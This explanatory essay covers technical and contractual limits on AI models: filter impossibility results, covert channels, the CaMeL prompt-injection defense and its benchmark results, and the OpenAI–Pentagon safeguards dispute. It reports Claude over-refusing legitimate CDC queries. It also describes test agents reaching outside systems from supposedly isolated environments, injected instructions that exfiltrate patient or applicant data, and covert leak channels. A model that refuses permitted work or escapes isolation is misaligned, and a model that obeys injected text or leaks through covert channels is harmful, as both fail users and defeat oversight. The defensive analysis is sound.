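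Glukhov and colleagues' second result covers texts of limited length, so it applies to real services. They assume that a model can follow an instruction to disguise its answer, and that a disguised forbidden text is still forbidden if the reader can recover the original. A filter that examines only the output cannot determine which disguises the reader can undo. Any text could therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must never be wrong can only permit everything or block everything.

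The result depends on strong assumptions. Existing models make mistakes when they transform text, though Glukhov and colleagues expect tools that run code to remove much of that obstacle. The result also assumes a user who is trying to get around the filter. The hospital's doctors have no reason to disguise an answer about antibiotics, so a filter meant to catch the model's accidental errors could still work well there. The result matters more to a developer who wants to keep weapon designs from a determined stranger. Glukhov and colleagues add that such a person can sometimes piece together forbidden information from individually harmless answers, which no check on single answers will catch. They recommend treating this as a security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

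Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a related conclusion. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a developer could build a model with harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones, because the filter lacks the computing time the model has to uncover what a prompt contains. For outputs, they prove the stronger result that in some cases even a filter that runs for longer than the model fails.

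Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that some models are impossible to filter, so nobody can promise a filter that works for every model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They concede that the models they construct are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. The theorems don't establish whether a given model is impossible to filter, or how often an ordinary filter will miss something.

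### A certain check with an uncertain verdict

The usual tool for a semantic rule is a *classifier*, a model trained on examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. The operator can place it where every answer must pass through it and nobody can tamper with it. A monitor can then enforce "release only answers that the classifier scores below 0.5" exactly, because comparing two numbers is a test on bytes. But the hospital wanted "release only harmless answers", and the monitor enforces that rule only as well as the score tracks harm. Better hardware cannot remove the classifier's errors, and a developer can only measure how common they are.

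Sometimes the rule can be rewritten instead. The hospital's dose filter may miss doses in free text, where a model may write "500 mg", "half a gram" or "the same as yesterday". If the model has to fill in a form with a drug from a menu, a number and a unit, and the doctor sees only that form, the filter can look up the drug and compare two quantities. It will then be right whenever the drug list is right. Glukhov and colleagues describe the most extreme version of this approach, in which a model may return only answers from a pre-approved set. This prevents unexpected outputs but removes most of what makes a language model useful.

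The form can still allow a harmful dose, because a dose under the list's maximum can harm a patient with failing kidneys. The operator has replaced a rule about harm with an exact rule that usually gives the same result, and someone with clinical knowledge has to decide whether it does so often enough.

### Proving that a system is safe

Some researchers want to do better than a score from a classifier. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof. They use "safety" in its ordinary sense and explicitly not in Schneider's. Their guarantee needs three components:

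- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain that description is.
- A *safety specification* states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The world model is included because people mostly care about outcomes. Without one, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, such as "no dose above the list's maximum". Adding a world model could in principle extend the proof to "no patient comes to harm from a dose". Ordinary testing, however extensive, would not count as verification, because Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier that can at least quantify what it has left unchecked.

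Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formalising a rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on facts far outside the conversation. A developer could instead require that the system never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a model. A simpler proxy for harm may work until a capable system optimises for it, at which point the system can satisfy the proxy and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system when its parts can't be defined. For example, nobody can define exactly what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to state.

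Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can include the world model's own unreliability, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps should give us confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps but about 37% over a thousand, so the guarantee weakens quickly as a system keeps running.

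They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This seems hasty, because a plan that works one time in ten may be dangerous, while a guarantee has to hold almost every time. They argue more convincingly, in their last reply, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing those assumptions down where others can examine them.

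*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, argues against relying on formal proofs to make AI safe, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and the physical world is not one. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool gave assurance that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but it could not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a safe landing. By one analysis the essay cites, perfect software would remove only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

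The essay applies the same reasoning to biology. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for proofs that a DNA synthesis machine will not make something harmful. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimated that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

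Part of this disagreement comes from treating two different rules as one. A reader who commented on the essay noted that Dalrymple and colleagues also list much narrower goals, such as synthesisers that provably cannot make particular pathogens and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A synthesiser can check an order against a list of known sequences without anyone having to simulate the DNA's effects on a body, though it will also pass a new pathogen that is not on the list. The critics' objections are strong against a proof that DNA is harmless, but weak against a proof that a machine applies its list correctly.

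There is more agreement about software. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified tools. One advocate of formal methods, replying to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepted most of its specific points but drew different conclusions, because he expects more powerful attackers and AI systems with much greater mathematical skill within a decade. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hospital's operator could prove that its address check admits only listed addresses for every possible request, but easier proofs would not supply a definition of "harmful".

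In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that guardrails merely try to prevent harm, and that against a superintelligent adversary the harm must be impossible under the laws of physics. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, proposed a different approach with colleagues in 2025. Ball and colleagues summarise it as a plan to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals, and to use it, among other things, to screen what more active systems do. They note that Bengio accepts that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, and they ask why anyone who had a trustworthy system that capable would keep using the untrusted one.

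## Withholding access: isolation, permissions and keys outside the model

An operator that cannot check every message a model tries to send can withhold the connections and keys needed to send messages. The model can generate any request, but the request can use only the access someone has given it. This is the strongest restraint an operator can build without special hardware, because it works the same way whether the model is following the operator's instructions, making a mistake or following a stranger's instructions.

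Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might do its job badly, or it might *leak*, passing the customer's data to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong results but generally has no evidence of a leak. Lampson called preventing leaks the *confinement problem*. He required that no confined program be able to leak, even if confinement stopped some programs from working. In the hospital's chat service, the model is the untrusted program and the patient's record is the private data.

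### How data gets out

Some of the escape routes on Lampson's list are obvious. A program can store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. It can also encode information in its bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak but still leaves perhaps a few bits. A chat service that charges by the token has the same weakness, because a model could leak a little information to somebody who saw only the invoice by making its answers slightly longer or shorter.

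The hardest routes to close are *covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, one program can send a signal by varying how heavily it loads the machine, and another can read it by measuring changes in the machine's speed. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the information through reliably, if slowly, as long as the load has any effect on speed.

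His simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He thought this impractical, because even asking the operating system for a file can send a signal. A looser rule lets the program call any program the customer trusts, and untrusted programs if they are confined too. For bills and covert channels he proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides in advance what will appear in them. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the program down until its load matched a fixed pattern. Where masking is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

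According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could close the ordinary channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. It is therefore practical for the hospital to keep its fourth promise, that the model cannot send data to outside addresses, for files, messages and web requests, but probably not for every bit that somebody might infer from timing. How much such a leak matters depends on the secret. A channel that carries a few bits an hour is nearly useless for copying a medical history, but it can reveal whether a patient has HIV, which takes only one bit.

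### Missing routes and blocked routes

Blocking a server's traffic with a firewall is easier to reverse than leaving out its network cable, and leaves more room for mistakes. Somebody would have to plug something in to connect a server that has no cable, whereas a server behind a firewall is already connected, with only a rule to discard the traffic. A gap in that rule may have been there since the first day, and nobody will notice it until something tries to get through.

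In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached other organisations' real systems from environments the companies had believed were isolated. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's cases arose in misconfigured evaluations. Such misconfiguration is weak evidence against isolation itself, but it is a good reason not to accept that an environment is isolated until someone has tested it.

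A *one-way link* carries data in only one direction, which makes it a middle option between a normal connection and none. It is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so software cannot reverse the flow. Ordinary internet connections need replies, so the link requires special software at both ends, and the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived. A chat service cannot use one for its main traffic, because it has to both receive questions and return answers. It could still use one to bring in updates to a drug database, or to send log entries to a machine that the hospital controls.

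Where a two-way route must exist, the operator can limit how fast data can leave by it. Anthropic does this to protect model weights under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing them. The method works because the weights are so large. If they take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabit per second, the transfer takes 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second, or 8 million seconds, which is about 93 days. That gives monitoring software a good chance of spotting the unusual traffic and blocking it. When Anthropic described the measure, it still expected to tighten the limits until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected.

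Bandwidth limits protect only large secrets, so the same limit would not protect the hospital's patient records. A five-kilobyte record is 40,000 bits and would take 0.04 seconds to send.

The limit is also a policy for Anthropic itself. The company's ASL-3 report lists two-party authorisation, a two-key design, among its security measures, but Anthropic reserves the right to change the measures or turn them off for a model it decides does not need them.

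### Keys that the model never holds

Most useful tools need to connect to something, so the operator also has to limit what the model can do through each connection. An operating system runs programs as separate *processes*, each with its own memory that the others cannot normally read. The operator can run the model's tools in one process and keep the passwords in another, inside a small program often called a broker. When the model produces the request "fetch the kidney results for patient 4417", the broker checks it, adds the password, contacts the records system and returns only the results. Somebody who tricks the model into printing its whole input will not find the password, because the broker never includes it in what the model receives.

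The broker may hold an *access token*, also called a *capability*, which is an unforgeable permission that software must hold to perform an action. The operator can limit the token to reading one patient's results, for example, and make it expire after five minutes. A thief who copies the token then has little time to use it, and nobody has to remember to withdraw the permission when the task is over. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a purpose-built hypervisor, the software layer that keeps programs sharing a machine apart. A dangerous model could reach devices and networks only through ports that the hypervisor had granted as capabilities.

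Narrow tokens still leave a gap when a task needs two permissions that are dangerous together. Suppose a doctor wants the model to read a referral letter and email some results, so the broker must allow both reading and sending. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send the results to a stranger and the model follows it, the broker receives a well-formed request for a permitted action. Security engineers call a program in the model's position a *confused deputy*, a term that The Next Web dates to 1988, because someone without authority tricks the program into using its authority for them. To stop this, the broker would need to track where the address in the request came from.

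### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system that tracks this. A *prompt injection* is text that causes a model to follow instructions its user did not intend. In the indirect form, an attacker hides the text in a web page, email or document that the model will read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes research since 2024 as converging on CaMeL's general approach, which leaves the model unchanged and puts a deterministic check between it and its tools.

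CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out a plan line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of the parts, which are easiest to follow through an example. A doctor types: "Email patient 4417's kidney results to the consultant named in the referral letter." The *privileged model* sees this request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

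```
letter  = open_letter(patient=4417)
address = ask_quarantined("Find the consultant's email address", letter)
results = get_kidney_results(patient=4417)
send_email(to=address, body=results)
```

The planning model finishes the plan before anything opens the letter, and it never sees the letter or the results. The *quarantined model* reads the letter but has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

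Suppose the letter contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to send the hospital's whole patient list to a stranger. The privileged model never reads that line, so the line adds no step to the plan. This property, called *control-flow integrity*, means that outside data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one. Simon Willison had proposed this split between two models in 2023.

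The split does not protect the values inside the plan. The hidden line might instead cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as the consultant's. The plan would still be correct, but its last step would send the results to the wrong person. CaMeL's main addition to Willison's idea deals with this case. The interpreter attaches two labels to every value, one recording its sources and the other who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

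The hospital's policy for `send_email` might allow an email only if the recipient is permitted to read its body. The stranger is not, so the interpreter blocks the email. It would also block an email to a genuine consultant who was missing from the list of permitted readers, and the doctor would then have to approve the consultant's address by hand.

These labels allow a finer rule than the two-state automaton that stopped the tools from sending anything once they had opened a patient's file. CaMeL could still allow a web search after the file was open if the query used only the name of a drug the doctor had typed, because nothing in the query came from the file.

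### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. Testers plant instructions in what the tools return, to pursue 35 attacker goals. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's original evaluation found that it eliminated nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Other groups' re-runs of CaMeL support the claim about attacks, but most show a much larger loss of performance.

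Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several cooperating agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public test. The researchers left out CaMeL's tool-call policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

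In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), who also built a competing system, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with the policies off and then on. Across two models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks without the policies and 37.5% with them. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so both percentages have margins of error above 20 points.

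On these figures, the policies stopped few extra attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. But in about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never call, so separation alone was usually enough. An attacker who knew that the plan couldn't be changed would target the values instead, which only the policies help protect.

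*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes another rival system, reports a third re-run. None of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The three tests used different models and set-ups, so their completion rates aren't directly comparable.

CaMeL fails many tasks because it has to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If the doctor asks the service to "do whatever the referral letter requests", the privileged model can't write the steps in advance. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks, which is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, poses the same problem. Garby and colleagues found that the privileged model sometimes solved it by writing a loop that could call any tool the file named. This let the file determine which tools were called, and an attack succeeded when the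 policies were off.

CaMeL reduces task completion less when the planner is better. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL does not check whether the data is true. If an attacker replaces an unpaid bill with his own and the user asks the agent to pay it, the payment follows the plan exactly. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers place this case outside the system's scope, and that other systems that track data also fail on it. In the hospital, a forged laboratory report could lead the service to recommend the wrong dose without any data leaving the building.

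CaMeL as built has not been proved secure, although The Next Web credits it with "provable security". Garby and colleagues note that nobody has proved its interpreter correct, and they found gaps in how it tracks data. One gap arises when a plan skips a branch. Suppose a plan sets a public variable to "positive" and changes it to "negative" if a patient's secret test result is negative. If the patient tests positive, the change never runs, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though it now reveals the result. The interpreter tracks only the run that happened, and Clarkson and Schneider showed that this kind of leak cannot be detected from a single run.

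Another gap lies outside the interpreter, in the ordinary software that asks the privileged model to try again when a plan fails. Whether a policy blocked the attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, which makes the block a covert channel in Lampson's sense. One bit is tolerable, but the loop can repeat, and twenty well-chosen attempts distinguish 2²⁰ values, more than a million, which is enough to pick out one patient in a large city.

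Garby and colleagues' own system closes these gaps with machine-checked proofs. Across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attack runs, and with GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the ordinary tasks. It achieves this partly by letting a plan *endorse* some untrusted data, which means declaring it fit for a sensitive use. Both successful attacks exploited a task that required the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the system blocked them when the researchers disabled endorsement.

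CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL system and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents handled that instruction as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third, whose privileged model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes each agent send its instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it.

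Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen at that position. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write long plans with a branch for each situation it could foresee, and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker who controls part of a web page can still push the agent into the wrong branch by showing it something false, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds checks on requests that leave the computer, but leaves open how to check the meaning of free text.

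CaMeLoT, a successor by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any of it runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses established verification software to search every path through them. It can therefore enforce rules such as "if the plan opens an incident ticket, it must eventually close it", which a monitor that can only halt a program cannot. When the check fails, the privileged model receives the offending path and tries to repair the plan. The translation assumes that loops might run any number of times, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

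### The fourth promise

For the hospital, CaMeL would be most useful if the service had to contact outside addresses, but most of the time it may not need to. The tools look up drugs, and the operator could copy the whole drug database into an isolated network every night over a one-way link. Queries about a patient's medicines would then never leave the network, so nobody would need to examine their contents, and the database company could not infer from the pattern of queries what the hospital was treating. In Lampson's terms, the nightly copy masks the channel. However, the database might be a day old, and doctors would have to do their own web searches because the service could not.

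The only remaining route out would carry answers to the hospital. If doctors also wanted the service to email consultants, the operator would have to open a second route and guard it with a policy like the one in the example. That part of the promise would then depend on a setting, correct labels and a complete list of readers, while the ban on web searches would still depend on there being no connection that could carry one.

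These measures restrain the model but not the operator, which writes the policies, runs the interpreter and can connect a new tool without the hospital seeing it. The hospital can limit the operator by having its own records system issue the access tokens. If each token covers one patient and works only for a few minutes after a doctor opens that patient's file, the operator cannot use it to browse other records. The operator can still copy whatever the service reads during those minutes.

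## The OpenAI–Pentagon agreement: safeguards run by the vendor compared with usage rules

In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to keep the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War) from using their models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human control. Anthropic relied on a written usage policy. OpenAI said it would run its own safeguards, and claimed that this made its limits "more enforceable".

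### Anthropic's usage policy

The fullest public account of Anthropic's arrangement is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in a lawsuit Anthropic brought. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. The usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

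The court called this policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov included software that gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* reports that Amodei, in a television interview,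 gave the example of the government buying commercial data about people and analysing it with AI. He said this was legal but had never been useful before.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

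### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and extended on 2 March, sets out three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

OpenAI described several safeguards behind these lines. The model runs only in the cloud, not on *edge devices* (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). OpenAI runs the protections around the model, which it calls the "safety stack". It keeps full discretion over them and can update the classifiers. It does not supply a model without safety training. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon. The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", with some restrictions.

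OpenAI argued that other companies had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov largely supports this. Whether OpenAI's own limits are enforceable depends on what each safeguard can do:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can show OpenAI | What depends on contract or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Use on a device with no link to the servers; use after OpenAI ends the service | That requests are arriving | Whether the model stays in the cloud |
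| Safety-trained model | Some requests, because the model usually refuses them | Nothing by itself | Whether OpenAI keeps supplying this version |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers they recognise, if OpenAI sets them to block | What they flag, if the results reach OpenAI | Which uses count as forbidden |
| Cleared staff | Only work that needs their approval | Whatever they are allowed to see | Their access and their clearances |
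| Contract wording | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |

Cloud-only deployment is the strongest of these safeguards. If the weights stay on servers that OpenAI controls, the Pentagon cannot train the refusals away, and OpenAI can switch the service off. However, OpenAI did not say who owns the cloud or who has administrator access to it. If government staff or a contractor have that access, they might be able to copy the weights or route requests around the filters.

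A classifier may catch some forbidden uses, but it cannot establish that none has taken place. OpenAI's claim that its architecture would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines is therefore too strong. For example, an analyst might ask the model to match a list of phone numbers against a table of locations. The same request could be used to search for hostages or to monitor protesters, and its text may not reveal whether the people are Americans or whether the analyst has legal authority. A large surveillance programme could also consist of thousands of requests that each look harmless.

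Claude Gov's risk scores also show that a monitor can run without the vendor seeing its results. On a classified network, OpenAI can learn from its classifiers only if the results can leave the network or a cleared employee is allowed to read them.

The 2 March update added a rule that a mechanism could enforce more easily. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. A gateway can check the account data in each request and reject those from the agencies' accounts, but it cannot stop another office from running a query and forwarding the answer to the NSA.

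OpenAI placed its cleared staff "in the loop" and described their duties as helping the government and improving the systems over time. Those duties would let employees notice a problem and raise it inside the company, but would not let them veto each request, although "in the loop" usually means that work cannot continue without the people involved. The employees also could not lawfully publish classified details of a breach, and the government can withdraw their clearances.

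### A weapon connected to a server

OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on an edge device, so a cloud-only contract could not cover one. The Decoder objected that a drone could get targeting decisions from a model on a remote server. That arrangement would involve neither edge deployment nor a human in the chain.

For example, software on the drone could describe three vehicles and send the description to the server. The model returns "vehicle 2", and the drone's own computer steers and fires. The model stays in the data centre throughout, so cloud-only deployment does not rule out this weapon. It does rule out a weapon that must keep querying the model after an enemy jams the link, and probably one that needs answers within milliseconds.

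The classifiers also have no sure way to recognise whether a person decides to fire, because the server may send exactly the same words to an officer who makes that decision and to a program that fires automatically. A mechanism that guaranteed human control would have to be in the weapon, which OpenAI does not build. It could be a firing circuit that needs an officer's key.

Besides the edge argument, OpenAI cited the safety stack, the contract, existing law and the cleared staff in its post, and said it was "confident that this cannot happen". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, told critics that the company meant its red lines and was not looking for loopholes, though he conceded that much depended on the details. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships, argued that people who distrust the government's reading of laws and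 contracts have no reason to think Anthropic's contract would have held. Neither addressed the server connection. Unless OpenAI can answer that point, its assurance about weapons depends mainly on the contract and on the Pentagon's willingness to follow it.

### "All lawful purposes"

The published contract text is narrower than the red lines. It forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". According to The Decoder, the relevant Pentagon directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment over the use of force, but doesn't define that term or always require a person's approval. If the Pentagon decided that a particular weapon needed no human control, the clause might allow the system to direct it independently, which the red line would forbid.

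OpenAI strengthened the surveillance text within days. The 2 March wording bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which covers Amodei's example. It does not address Anthropic's other concern, that the model might collect more than its user intended, because the clause prohibits only intentional surveillance.

OpenAI also said that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so a later change in them would not loosen the limits. The excerpt gives a date for the weapons directive but not for the policy in the phrase "Department policy requires human control". The full contract might show whether a later policy could loosen that limit, but OpenAI has not published it.

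Mulligan is right that Anthropic's limits were also only promises on paper. But it is easier to tell when someone has broken an outright ban on a use than a ban that depends on what the law requires, because the outright ban leaves less room for interpretation. OpenAI's rule is looser than Anthropic's, but OpenAI has some chance of detecting a breach, which Anthropic had no way to do, and a better way to act on one. OpenAI names terminating the contract as its remedy, and if it controls the servers, it can enforce the termination immediately. Anthropic would have had to rely on the Pentagon to stop running Claude.

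OpenAI's claim that its agreement is more enforceable is therefore plausible if it means that OpenAI has more power over the service, but not if it means that the rule is stricter. In a memo to employees obtained by the news site The Information, Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". This seems unfair to cloud-only deployment, which gives OpenAI a power that Anthropic lacked, but it is closer to the truth about the promise to verify every red line. Amodei was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had dropped his company.

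### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon justified the designation with a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had told a federal appeals court in reply that it had no "kill switch" and could not see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them.

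The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down its model after supplying it to the Pentagon or a contractor. It also accepted that the deployed model does not change by itself, and that to change it Anthropic must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use. The evidence came from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector work, but the government had good reason to rebut it and submitted nothing that did. The court found the designation unlawful.

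The Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (2026) explains. Unlike the first court, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon, upholding the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national-security work. The majority noted that Anthropic already builds restrictions into the model.

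The factual findings are compatible, because a company that cannot reach a deployed model can still decide, before delivery, which requests the next one will refuse. The Pentagon's testing reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because testers can try only a sample of possible requests. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

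Michael's fear of interference during an operation applies better to the arrangement OpenAI describes. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers, and it has full discretion over the safety stack. The published excerpts do not prevent it from tightening a filter during an operation. The unpublished terms may prevent this, or the Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more.

The ruling could also discourage OpenAI from using its control. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national-security officials urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. If they are right, OpenAI could block a use within minutes but might then lose its government business.

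On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The dispute was still open in late November 2026.

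### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a contract document called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, the news site that published the story, had obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, a Pentagon representative later told reporters that no active contract contains the phrase.

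The denials may be true, but the records give some reason to doubt them. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the Pentagon marked none of the released documents as a draft. A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number, P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the disputed clause was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI signed the page three weeks before it announced its agreement for classified networks, so even a signed clause would not prove what the later agreement requires.

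Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose work gives it good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

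OpenAI could grant such a request, whatever the Pentagon meant, because it has full discretion over the safety stack and can weaken it. It could raise a classifier's threshold or train a more compliant model while keeping the deployment in the cloud and the red lines on its website, and the public would have no way to tell.

### Whom the safeguards protect

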